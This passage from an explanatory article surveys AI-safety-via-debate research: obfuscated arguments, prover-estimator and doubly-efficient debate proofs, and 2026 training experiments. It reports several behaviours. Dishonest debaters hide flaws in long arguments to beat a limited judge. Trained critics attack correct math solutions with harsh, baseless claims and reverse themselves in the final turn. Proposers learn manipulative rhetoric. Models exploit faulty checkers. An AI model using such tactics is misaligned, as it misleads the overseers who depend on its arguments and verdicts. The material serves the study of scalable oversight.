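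The earlier patches may have helped expose the problem. Barnes and Christiano also give examples of the tactic in free-text debates, but say it is less clearly useful there because a dishonest debater already has easier options, such as ambiguity and changing the subject. Structured rounds and cross-examination closed off those options, leaving obfuscation.

### The fall from NEXP to MA

The proof that debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which Barnes and Christiano never expected of real debaters. They hoped instead that a trained model would have clever internal representations of a problem and could unpack just the parts a judge needed to see.

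Obfuscated arguments undermine this hope, because a critic with limited computing power may have no better way to find an error than checking steps at random. Random checks work if the argument is short, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion fails only when many steps do. For example, if at least a tenth of the steps would have to be wrong, 44 random checks would find a wrong one 99% of the time, however long the argument is. But the judge can no longer trust a long argument in which a single error could make the conclusion fail.

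Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, named for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, a wizard of unlimited power whom Arthur does not trust, gives Arthur a complete proof. Arthur has polynomial time and may toss coins to decide what to check, and he must accept good proofs and reject bad ones with high probability. The entire proof must therefore be short enough for him to read. MA is a slightly larger relative of NP, the class in which one system offers an argument and nobody replies. The critic's replies had raised debate to PSPACE and then to NEXP, but in this analysis they add almost nothing to the range of questions the judge can settle. A critic can still save the judge time by pointing to an error in a proof that both debaters have read.

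Barnes and Christiano thought this limit had caused serious problems in the human debates, because experts are often justifiably sure of things they could not prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. A physicist may know from working many problems that an approach based on conservation of energy tends to give the right answer where adding up forces goes wrong, but have no short argument that shows this.

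Trained models are likely to have much more knowledge of this kind. In principle, a debater could defend a rule of thumb by claiming that it worked on both halves of the training data, and the opponent could challenge the claim about either half. But a model does not keep a record of how well each rule worked on each example, so neither debater would know which half to challenge. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that a model may answer a question in a few steps using what it has learned, while a version of the same reasoning that people could check might be as long as the training data.

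### Patches that readers and researchers proposed

Readers of Barnes and Christiano's post soon suggested repairs. One proposed that the honest debater start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano had looked for signs that would settle such a debate. One possible sign is that an obfuscated argument differs from the reasoning that led the debater to its belief, but an honest argument also differs from that reasoning once the debater has replaced every intuition with steps a layperson can follow.

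An expert may still sense that something is wrong, but the only reason may be a feeling, built up over many problems, that this approach gets messy and another is cleaner. Barnes said she might find an argument about mechanics a bit fishy if it avoided energy, but would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics. The judge likewise doesn't know what a reasonable argument looks like on any question that needs a debate, so the second debate can end in the same stalemate as the first, with one expert reporting a suspicion and the other denying it.

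Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge understands, and then quote from each other's text. If a step had no support, the honest debater could point to the gap. The reply in the comments was that this works, and is close to how debate might run in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write down, which is the MA limit again. At 20 words a claim, the depth-20 argument would be about 20 million words long, and ten more levels would make it a thousand times longer. Writing everything out also removes much of the need for a debate, since a model trained to imitate a human checker could read the full text and look for errors.

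Banning a style of argument would not have worked in the physics debates, because the dishonest arguments had no distinctive style. Honest and dishonest arguments alike were long, complicated and dependent on every step, so a ban broad enough to catch the dishonest ones would also have excluded the honest ones. A ban is the natural answer to the RSA example, where the dishonest case depends on a search that everyone knows to be hard. Barnes hoped such bans could help more generally, and suggested to Filan that the rules could forbid political appeals or other harmful rhetoric.

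*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a more technical patch, which tests whether the proposer can answer the kind of question its argument depends on. In the RSA case, the critic chooses two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of the proposer whether the product has a factor in a certain range. The critic knows the factors, so if the copy confidently denies that there is one in that range, the critic can prove it wrong. The patch requires that the critic can write questions whose answers it already knows, and that the copy cannot tell these questions from real ones.

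The same post gives a counterexample. Cryptographic hash functions scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can predict the output without computing it. In a proof-of-work puzzle, such as those used by some digital currencies, the solver receives a random string and must find a second string that makes the hash of the two meet a rare condition. Making up such a puzzle with a known answer is as hard as solving one, so the critic cannot plant one. A commenter also objected that the copy could just say "I don't know" to the planted question. The critic would then have to show that the planted question and the original are equally hard, and the respondent conceded that nobody knew how to formalise this usefully.

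### The same problem in iterated amplification

Obfuscation can occur without an opponent. It also affects iterated amplification, a related method of Christiano's that Barnes expected to share debate's weaknesses. In this method, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, the current model answers those, and the person combines the answers. A new model learns to give the combined answer directly, then answers the easier questions in the next round. After many rounds, the model should answer as a huge tree of people would, each working on a small piece of the question.

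*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presents iterated amplification as a method for tasks that an expert can split up but cannot solve directly. In the paper's experiments, models trained this way learned the test tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. But those tasks came with simple ways of splitting them, so the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when a split produces questions that the model cannot answer.

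Such a split is amplification's version of an obfuscated argument. Suppose someone asks whether RSA-2048 is prime and divides the question into a million smaller ones, each asking whether the number has a factor in one range. A model that always answers "no" will be wrong on at most two of them, an accuracy of at least 99.9998%. The combined answer, that the number is prime, is still wrong, and the next model learns to repeat it. A person may choose a bad split like this by accident. According to a reply under Barnes and Christiano's post, the overseer cannot always distinguish such a tree of questions from one with a good split and a right answer without expanding the whole tree.

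By early 2021 Barnes had stopped working on debate. She told Filan that obfuscated arguments, unlike ambiguity, would need "a completely different approach". The candidate was imitative generalisation, another of Christiano's ideas. It aims to check a model's learned rules of thumb once, in advance, so that debaters can rely on them later. To label dog breeds, for instance, training would search for a written guide that people find plausible and that helps them label the known pictures correctly. A guide that identified huskies by the snow in the background might fit the known pictures, but people would reject it as unreasonable. Barnes said nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work, because a guide containing everything a large model has learned would be far too long to read. In 2025, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still listed obfuscated arguments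 as an unsolved problem for debate, two months before prover-estimator debate offered a partial repair.

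## Repair by proof: prover-estimator debate and its successors

After obfuscated arguments ended the OpenAI trials, work on a repair moved to complexity theory. Theorists defined what the debaters and the judge can do, then tried to prove that no dishonest strategy wins, instead of changing a rule and waiting for someone to beat it.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. Their example is a language model that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost a company millions but nobody can pay lawyers to read a whole contract for every training example. In their protocol, the proposer writes out all the reasoning behind its answer in steps a person could judge, the critic points to one step, and the judge rules on that step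 alone.

If the reasoning takes T steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps of computation to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The guarantee covers every problem whose solution people could check if they had enough time. It also holds for inconsistent judges, in a version where the proposer predicts how often people would approve each step and the critic can challenge a prediction. The theorists checked the main theorem for this case by computer, using the proof language Lean.

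Obfuscation cannot arise here, because the whole argument is written out and an honest critic has time to check all of it. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues later noted that a model defending a large program would have to document every piece of it in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

Recursion would avoid most of this writing. Suppose an argument has a thousand steps, and each needs another thousand to justify it to a person. The full version has a million steps, but the debaters could write out the top thousand and then only the thousand behind the disputed step. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this makes obfuscated arguments possible again, because the critic has to choose a step to dispute before anyone has expanded it.

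### The moves of prover-estimator debate

In June 2025 the same three theorists proposed a recursive protocol in which the critic no longer has to find the false step. They call the proposer the prover. The critic becomes an estimator, who only has to say how likely things are to be true. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a simplified account of the game, which runs roughly as follows:

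1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few parts. An agreed rule determines whether the claim is true, given which parts are true.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each part and says how these probabilities depend on one another.
4. The prover has to say whether the estimator's figure for the claim was too high, too low or about right. If the figures for the parts imply a different probability for the claim, the prover gains by naming the right direction and loses by naming the wrong one.
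5. The prover picks a part. It becomes the new claim, and the players return to step 2.
6. At the last level the judge rules on the claim directly, and the prover is paid according to how far off the estimator was, again only for naming the right direction.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so a late gain can outweigh all earlier losses. The prover also gets a small opening reward, which increases with how much the estimator agrees with the prover's answer.

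The four-claim obfuscated argument shows why this helps. Exactly one of its four claims is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator can say just that, which gives each claim a 75% chance of being true and makes the conclusion certainly false. These figures are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in step 4. It then has to pick a claim and say whether 75% is too high or too low. If the judge can rule on the claim directly and the prover says "too low", its expected gain is

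0.75 × (1 − 0.75) + 0.25 × (0 − 0.75) = 0

"Too high" also yields zero. The estimator only has to report its uncertainty accurately, whereas the critic under the older rules had to pick the false claim.

### Stable and unstable arguments

A dishonest estimator can use the same answer against an honest prover. Suppose an argument has ten parts, all true, and the conclusion needs all ten. The estimator declares the conclusion false and says that one part is wrong but it cannot tell which, so it gives each part a 90% chance of being true. It is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1 off on each part, so the prover can win little on any part. The stakes would have to rise more than tenfold each round for the prover to come out ahead.

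Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. Let pᵢ be the correct probability for part i, which is 1 if the part is true and 0 if it is false, and let qᵢ be the estimator's probability. Let P and Q be the probabilities that the claim is true under the two sets of figures. The argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if

|pᵢ − qᵢ| < ε for every part i implies |P − Q| < ρε

If every part's probability is off by less than ε, the claim's probability is off by less than ρ times ε. So ρ limits how much errors can grow from the parts to the claim. The table below compares two rules for an argument with ten true parts, when the estimator may be off by 0.1 on each.

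| The conclusion holds if | False parts needed to overturn it | Largest possible error about the conclusion | Growth of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| all ten parts are true | 1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| at least six parts are true | 5 | 0.2 | 2 |

An error of 0.1 on each of ten parts adds up to one false part on average. Under the first rule, one false part overturns the conclusion, so these errors can overturn it every time. Under the second, the estimator must make five parts false at once, which it can do at most one time in five.

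This definition also had to be patched. The first version of the proof required each estimate to stay within ε of the truth whatever the earlier parts had turned out to be, so errors could not cluster. Under that requirement, the conclusion of the six-of-ten argument would fail only about 0.16% of the time, the chance that at least five of ten independent 10% risks come true. But an estimator that makes its errors coincide can raise the failure rate to 20%, so the main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake, and are co-authors of the July 2026 version, whose definition limits the error in each part's overall probability.

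An honest prover can build a stable argument if enough independent evidence supports every judgement it relies on. The prover can then combine the evidence by vote, a method John von Neumann used in the 1950s to design reliable machines from unreliable components. For a large program, the evidence might be a broad set of tests, none of which has to be decisive. But the judge cannot establish independence by examining each piece of evidence separately. For example, someone has to know that ten studies share one faulty dataset in order to count them as a single piece of evidence.

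### What the theorem guarantees

For a debate with d levels in which errors grow at most by a factor ρ at each level, the corrected proof gives two bounds on the prover's average reward:

- **Completeness.** A prover that can correctly answer every part of a stable argument earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, however powerful the estimator.
- **Soundness.** For any prover, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to at most c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where c is the share of questions the prover answers correctly.

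With ρ = 2 and d = 4, an honest prover earns at least 1/32, or about 0.031. A prover that is right 70% of the time earns at most about 0.022 plus η, the estimator's margin of error, which more computation can reduce.

In the completeness argument, an estimator that lies about the original question can either keep lying until the judge exposes it in the last round or return to the truth earlier, which makes its estimates inconsistent at that point. Either way, the prover gains more than it has lost so far. Stability prevents the estimator from returning to the truth gradually, through errors too small to reduce its payoff much.

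Soundness does not require stability, because the estimator can still beat a dishonest prover that offers an unstable argument. An honest prover that can find only unstable arguments also loses, because the protocol cannot distinguish its arguments from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety.

The honest estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not vastly more. Halving η roughly quadruples the required estimator's size. The size also grows exponentially with the number of parts in a split, because the estimator must represent a probability for every combination of true and false parts. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations and twenty have over a million, so the theorem requires splits with few parts.

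A more serious limit is that the proof only shows that such an estimator exists. It constructs one by repeatedly finding a test the prover could use to tell the estimates from the truth, then adjusting the estimates until no such test remains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run this procedure, because every adjustment uses the true answers. Training would have to find a similar estimator without those answers. The guarantee also applies to the average over many questions, so individual estimates can still be wrong.

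The estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. They add that the prover's average reward could be used to check whether training had worked, since a prover without good arguments would score below a known threshold. This check would be valuable where nobody has the right answers, but it relies on an estimator close to the one in the proof. With a weaker estimator, a high reward might mean only that the prover had learned to beat it.

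### Barnes's objection

Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the technical work impressed her, but she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading.

Barnes thought obfuscated arguments might rarely matter in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because an honest debater can usually find a short, stable argument for what it knows. She thought her human debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But she also saw easy counterexamples. A model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing translated texts may recognize a correct translation but have no compact argument to prove it is correct.

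The other possibility is a protocol that can tell whether the debaters understand a long argument's structure well enough to quickly spot which branch contains a flaw. A mathematician can often tell that a proposed lemma is wrong, but nobody can tell which range of numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048. Such a protocol could accept some long, unstable arguments, whereas prover-estimator debate rejects them all.

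Irving agreed with her comment and hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to expose obfuscation, because he thought later studies had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate-based safety case, asked why the result should not count as a significant advance. He suggested that Barnes might already have seen obfuscation as a threat only to completeness, or might think the proof's estimator too inefficient to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem, because anyone can make a protocol sound by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part is accepting the honest arguments among them. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples in the original post.

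Her objection is strong, because the theorem puts the difficulty into the stability condition. In the same thread she noted that the condition excludes any proof that needs all its steps to be correct. The protocol still improves on ignoring long arguments, since it rewards the prover for finding a stable one. How often a stable argument exists is an empirical question. Pfau suggested testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge cannot. He found it unclear what independent evidence would look like there.

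Other readers questioned other assumptions. One asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. In the four-claim example, such a prover would pick the false claim, say "too high" and gain 0.75. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models with access to the same knowledge, and that the result fails if the prover is much stronger. Another reader imagined judges who always find gloomy claims improbable. Because the prover chooses the claims, it can steer the debate towards those the judges get wrong. Irving accepted that systematic bias can break the scheme, and gave the example of AI systems that do safety research, since people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work.

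### A simpler protocol and a limit on all of them

Two of the researchers who corrected the stability definition also led work on a simpler game, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The proposer splits a claim into parts and says which are true. If the critic shows that the conclusion depends too delicately on the parts, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a part at random, and the debate continues on that part until the judge rules on a single final claim.

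Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 published papers support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers do not support it, so a critic who picks one of the 66 at random has a better than one-in-four chance of finding an error. If the proposer says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and the critic can object that the argument is too sensitive.

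For other rules, the critic picks each part with a probability proportional to its weight. The weights are chosen to have the smallest possible sum, provided that any set of parts whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This sum is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the ρ of the corrected stability condition. If the conclusion needs all ten parts, each weighs 1 and the sum is 10. If it needs any six of the ten, any five false parts overturn it, so each weighs 1/5 and the sum is 2.

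A false answer then loses a debate of depth d with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that minimum is 1 in 64, so 293 repeated debates would catch a false answer at least 99% of the time. If every split had 99 parts, the full argument would have 970,299 final claims.

Li and colleagues keep the stability requirement but assume less about the critic. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator needs a strategy fitted to the particular prover, and the result holds on average. In their protocol, one simple strategy works against every proposer and on every question. The critic does not have to know whether any part is true. Knowing where the flaw is gives a proposer no advantage, because the critic chooses at random. The honest proposer still has to know the answer to every part, and the judge still has to be right about the final claims.

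The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, something the players can consult but not look inside. When the final claims are all different questions, the critic and the judge together must examine a number of them proportional to ρᵈ. For an argument that splits each claim into two necessary parts, ρ is 2 and ρᵈ is the total number of final claims, so they must examine at least 80% of the claims to be right nine times in ten. Li and colleagues thus proved a version of what Barnes and Christiano had concluded six years earlier, that debaters with limited computing power could only check such arguments at random.

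The proof leaves two options open. A protocol might use the critic's own ability to solve the problems, which could provide what Barnes asked for. Or it might use known structure in human judgement instead of treating it as a black box, though Li and colleagues think the classical methods for this would need something like the source code of human judgement, which seems implausible.

Dropping the opponent does not avoid the difficulty either. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that one of two debaters can be relied on to be truthful, so *How to Avoid Debate* considers a single system that has to convince a judge. One of their methods works if the conclusion would survive a small share of wrong human judgements. If it would survive errors in 1% of them, the judge needs on the order of a hundred spot checks. Li and colleagues show that this robustness is a special case of low sensitivity. Chen,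 Kalai and Xi also cite a proof that no single-system method works for all computations of this kind, since some depend on every judgement being right.

### Debaters who have to learn what the judge accepts

These proofs assume that the debaters already know how the judge would rule, or can predict it well. A trained model has to learn this from verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that a theory of oversight should start from this learning problem. They expect that an AI system's advantage over people will probably come more from facts it has learned about the world than from raw computing power. They add that training may not find a winning honest strategy even if one exists.

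In this model, questions arrive one at a time. The proposer gives an answer, the two debaters argue, and the judge says which answer the debate supports. The debaters see that verdict but never the true answer. The measure of success is how many wrong answers the proposer gives in total.

In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and the proposer has two arguments to choose from. One is decisive and makes the judge rule correctly, whatever the critic replies. With the other, the judge follows the critic. The proposer doesn't know the right answer or which argument is decisive, and it keeps using any combination of answer and argument that wins.

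Suppose the critic aims to minimise its worst-case losses. In the worst case, the proposer finds the decisive argument immediately and the critic loses every round, so every strategy is equally good by this standard, including always agreeing. But the proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument, and a critic that always agrees then lets it win forever. Lechner and colleagues fix this problem by counting only the losses the critic could have avoided. The critic should then always object, and the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, however many rounds follow. The failure may be less likely in real training, because a critic rewarded for each win would have a reason to object.

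In another example, opposed debaters who follow the corrected objective can still be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues conclude that training with cooperating systems deserves more attention. But their cooperating debaters try in good faith to find the truth, and debate was meant to solve the problem that a trained system might not.

Their result on judge errors matters more for patching. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, a few wrong labels leave the learner with an error rate that eventually approaches the rate of wrong labels. In debate, judge errors can cause a larger number of learner mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which the learner makes fewer than nine mistakes on average if the judge is reliable, but at least 1,500 if the judge errs about 1,000 times. The ratio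 of learner mistakes to judge errors can grow with the difficulty of the learning problem. A patch that leaves the judge slightly unreliable may therefore leave the trained model much less reliable.

### An attempt to train the game

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train prover-estimator debate with language models. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that one answer was correct. The prover split this claim into subclaims, the estimator gave each a probability, and the prover chose where to continue. Stronger commercial models replaced the human judge and decided by majority vote over repeated checks.

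Both players started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration, using its Brier score, the squared gap between its probability and the judge's ruling. They updated the prover every fifth iteration by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding subclaims where the estimator was wrong and for splits that led to correct final answers.

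Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. The largest took four days to run 120 iterations. In a sample debate after training the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted from the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it had access to the passage.

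Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between incentives and optimisation. A game may reward honesty at equilibrium without giving training a usable way to get there. In their account, the failures reinforced one another: incoherent subclaims made the judge's rulings noisy, the noise kept the estimator inaccurate, and the prover could learn little from an inaccurate estimator.

Guan and Hou call these failures structural and say scale does not explain them, but their experiment cannot establish that. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and the prover got no direct reward for coherent splits. Their training also differed from the game in the theorem, where the estimator's reward is the exact opposite of the prover's. They did not test obfuscation because training had already failed without it. The result does show that the protocol's incentives are not enough when the players lack the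 skills the proof assumes. Guan and Hou suggest first obtaining reliable rulings and an accurate estimator, then training the two players together, and only then trying obfuscated arguments.

### How a proof works as a patch

A proof can block a whole class of tricks, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas the patches of 2019 and 2020 each blocked a trick that someone had already used. In Li and colleagues' model, a false answer has a known minimum chance of being caught, whatever argument backs it. More optimisation pressure cannot lower that minimum as long as the assumptions hold.

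The guarantee then depends on the proof's assumptions, which can fail in different ways. If an honest prover cannot find a stable argument, the protocol rejects a true answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe. If evidence that looks independent is not, a majority vote can make a false conclusion look well supported. A biased judge causes the same kind of harm. A dishonest prover has a reason to look for such cases, and the proof does not help detect them. Checking a proof in Lean can catch an error like the one in the first stability theorem, but it cannot show that ten pieces of evidence are independent or that a judge is unbiased.

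## Critics that learn to attack correct answers

The players in Guan and Hou's prover-estimator game learned almost nothing. In July 2026, Lennie Wells, Joan Velja and colleagues reported that both players did learn when trained in a simpler debate game. The proposer got better at mathematics, and the critic got better at persuading the judge to reject correct solutions.

### The training runs

In this game, the proposer solves a problem, the critic attacks the solution, and the judge decides whether the solution is valid. The two-turn version ends with the critique. In the four-turn version, the proposer rebuts the critique and the critic replies, so the critic has the last word in both versions. The proposer chooses which answer to defend, whereas most earlier experiments assigned each debater an answer. Wells and colleagues also considered having two debaters offer rival solutions, but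 the debaters often produced essentially the same solution and then argued over trivial details.

The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a public collection of competition questions. Both debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and weaker model, in the first set of runs and the same Qwen model as the debaters in the second. The judge never saw the correct answers, and training did not change it.

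Each training step used 64 problems, with eight debates on each. Training compared the proposer's reward in each debate with its average over the eight, then made above-average attempts more likely. It did the same for the critic, using the critic's own rewards. A hundred steps cost about $250.

Two runs without a critic served as reference points. Wells and colleagues expected consultancy, in which the judge rules on the solution alone, to do worst, because the weak judge's mistakes would obscure much of the useful signal. The consultant in this run chose its own answer, unlike the human consultants of 2023. The researchers expected the best results from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from checking the answer against a known correct one.

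### Better solutions and worse verdicts

With the weak judge, the proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run, and both versions of debate finished, as expected, above consultancy and below RLVR. With the stronger judge, the four runs were hard to tell apart. That judge could already distinguish right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly when training began, so a critic could add little.

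Over the same period, in the four-turn run with the weak judge, the share of correct verdicts dropped steeply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The stronger judge got worse in the same way, but more slowly and by less.

The transcripts showed two habits behind this. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, calling it incomplete or short of a proof even when nothing was wrong with it. In the four-turn version, it also learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, then declare it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

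The rise in accuracy over consultancy is the weaker of the two findings. It comes from a single random seed, though Wells and colleagues say their other, smaller experiments were consistent with it. They hoped for a positive result and worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy. The debaters' prompts also contained a note about seeking the truth, whose effect nobody measured. The study also lacked a comparison with a fixed, untrained critic. When Arcadia Alignment, a research group, made that comparison using best-of-N selection instead of training, optimising the critic added almost nothing.

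The dataset was also easy for these models. Kenton and colleagues argue that the Qwen model had largely mastered MATH before training, both as a solver and as a judge. They think Wells and colleagues therefore limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly 500 to 600 words, to weaken it artificially so that it had something to learn.

The finding about the critic is harder to dismiss, because the critic's habits emerged with both judges even though uneven prompt tuning would favour debate. The easy dataset may have strengthened these habits, though, because a critic has few real errors to find when most solutions are correct.

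### Why attacking everything pays

Wells and colleagues blame two features of the rules. The critic earns reward only when the judge rejects the solution, so it gains nothing by being honest about a correct one. It also speaks last, so the proposer cannot expose a false claim the critic makes in its final turn.

The first incentive can be strong. Suppose 90% of solutions are correct and the judge always rejects a wrong solution when the critic objects. A critic that objects only to wrong solutions wins 10% of its debates. If harsh, baseless attacks fool the judge half the time, a critic that attacks every solution wins 55%. On a harder dataset where half the solutions are correct, attacking every solution raises the win rate from 50% to 75%, which is a smaller gain but still a large one.

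Telling the critic to be honest does not remove this incentive. Wells and colleagues distinguish a training run's starting point, which includes the prompts and the initial model, from the rules that drive it, and they suspect that the starting point's influence may fade as training goes on. Kenton and colleagues found an example in their own debate runs, where a critic told to confirm correct solutions and another told to make the strongest case against every solution behaved alike after training.

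Wells and colleagues therefore think the flaw lies in the protocol, and expect it to recur with other models and tasks. The stronger judge delayed the problem but did not prevent it, which gives their view some support.

### Whether bad verdicts matter if solutions improve

Kenton and colleagues would deploy the trained proposer without its critic. In a post about their study, they argue that it is acceptable for the critic to lie as long as the proposer's first answer improves. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as hard as possible whatever the client has done.

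There is a mathematical reason why solutions can improve while most verdicts are wrong. The proposer learns from the difference between its rewards for good and bad attempts, so a judge that rejects nearly everything can still teach it something. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, express this with a quantity called Youden's index:

J = P(accept | correct) − P(accept | wrong)

In their model of training, accuracy rises towards 100% if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and falls towards zero if J is negative. When they trained a small model to write Python programs with randomly flipped rewards, the trend in accuracy reversed at J = 0, as predicted. The examples below use invented judges and assume that 90% of solutions are correct. They show how weakly J is related to the share of correct verdicts.

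| Judge | Accepts correct solutions | Accepts wrong solutions | J | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nearly everything | 90% | 90% | 0 | 82% |
| Rejects most things, wrong solutions more often | 20% | 5% | 0.15 | 27.5% |
| Rejects most things, correct solutions more often | 5% | 20% | −0.15 | 12.5% |

The first judge is right 82% of the time but gives the proposer no useful training signal. The second is wrong nearly three times in four but still pushes the proposer towards correct solutions. Progress is slow because the average strength of the signal is proportional to J when training compares each reward only with the group's average, as Wells and colleagues did.

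The effect of a checker's mistakes on training also depends on the kind of mistake. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic using a checker with deliberate errors. When the checker rejected correct answers written in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with an accurate checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model began writing code-like text with made-up results, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found the same broad pattern. Wrongly rejecting correct answers mostly weakens the training signal, while wrongly accepting bad ones can ruin training if the model learns how to trigger the mistake.

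A critic that attacks everything causes wrongful rejections, the milder kind of error. That probably explains why accuracy kept rising in the runs by Wells and colleagues. But the checkers in these studies were fixed programs, whereas a critic keeps adapting. If the critic gets the judge to reject right and wrong solutions equally often, J falls to zero. The signal becomes sparse well before that. If the judge accepts only 2% of solutions, about 85% of groups of eight will contain no accepted solution, and the proposer learns nothing from a group in which every reward is the same.

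J could also turn negative. A careful solution with many steps may give the critic more to quibble with than a short wrong one, and training would then favour the wrong one. Nobody has shown that this happens, but in preliminary runs at Google DeepMind with no limit on critique length, the critic hacked the judge and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Rising accuracy early in a run is therefore weak evidence that an unreliable judge is harmless.

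Side effects are possible even when J is positive. One model in the arithmetic experiments learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English. A proposer whose critic always claims that steps are missing might similarly learn to pad its solutions. Padding would be a nuisance in mathematics, but in a research report it could make real errors harder to find.

Self-play raises another concern because the same model learns both to propose answers and to make baseless attacks. Kenton and colleagues favour debate largely because rewarding bad behaviour in training can make a model behave badly more generally. That argument also applies to a critic rewarded for lying. They leave the effect of debate training on deception and similar behaviour to future work.

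Such a run would also be hard to monitor on tasks without known answers, because a fall in the proposer's win rate could mean worse solutions or a more persuasive critic. Wells and colleagues suggest occasionally checking the judge on questions with known answers. This would reveal the problem if the critic behaves the same way on both kinds of question.

### Penalising baseless critiques

The first patch Wells and colleagues propose is a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that a critique is baseless. This gives the critic a reason to be honest, but somebody has to decide whether the proposer has succeeded. If the same judge decides, the patch relies on the judgement that the critic has already learned to exploit.

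The penalty also has to be the right size. Let a win be worth 1 to the critic. Suppose a baseless attack on a correct solution raises its chance of winning by 0.4, and a valid objection to a wrong solution raises it by 0.3, since the judge would have rejected some wrong solutions anyway. The proposer complains about every critique, and the judge upholds 50% of its complaints about baseless ones and 10% of those about valid ones. To deter baseless attacks, the penalty must be more than

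0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

To leave valid objections worth making, it must be less than

0.3 / 0.1 = 3

Any penalty between these values works at first. But the proposer now gains by complaining persuasively, even when its complaints have no merit. If it learns to win 40% of its complaints about valid objections, the upper limit falls to 0.75, and any penalty large enough to stop the baseless attacks would also deter valid objections. The judge would then accept more wrong solutions, which is the more dangerous error.

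Proposers learn to persuade when the rules let them. When Kenton and colleagues gave the proposer a final rebuttal before a deliberately weakened judge, it began using bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. The rebuttal still made the verdicts more reliable in that experiment, so allowing one may be worthwhile even if the proposer misuses it.

A critic could also avoid the penalty by being vague. A remark that a step "may need more justification" is hard to prove baseless and may still sway an unsure judge. The natural next patch would require every critique to identify a particular step and the alleged error in it, and the judge would then have to decide whether each critique was specific enough.

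Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict on fixed solutions with known answers, but the critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded it only for recognising correct solutions, it learned to do so well, so the difficulty lay in convincing the judge. Rewarding honesty may therefore be too weak an incentive by itself to produce useful critiques, at least when the judge is stubborn or inconsistent.

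### Simultaneous final statements

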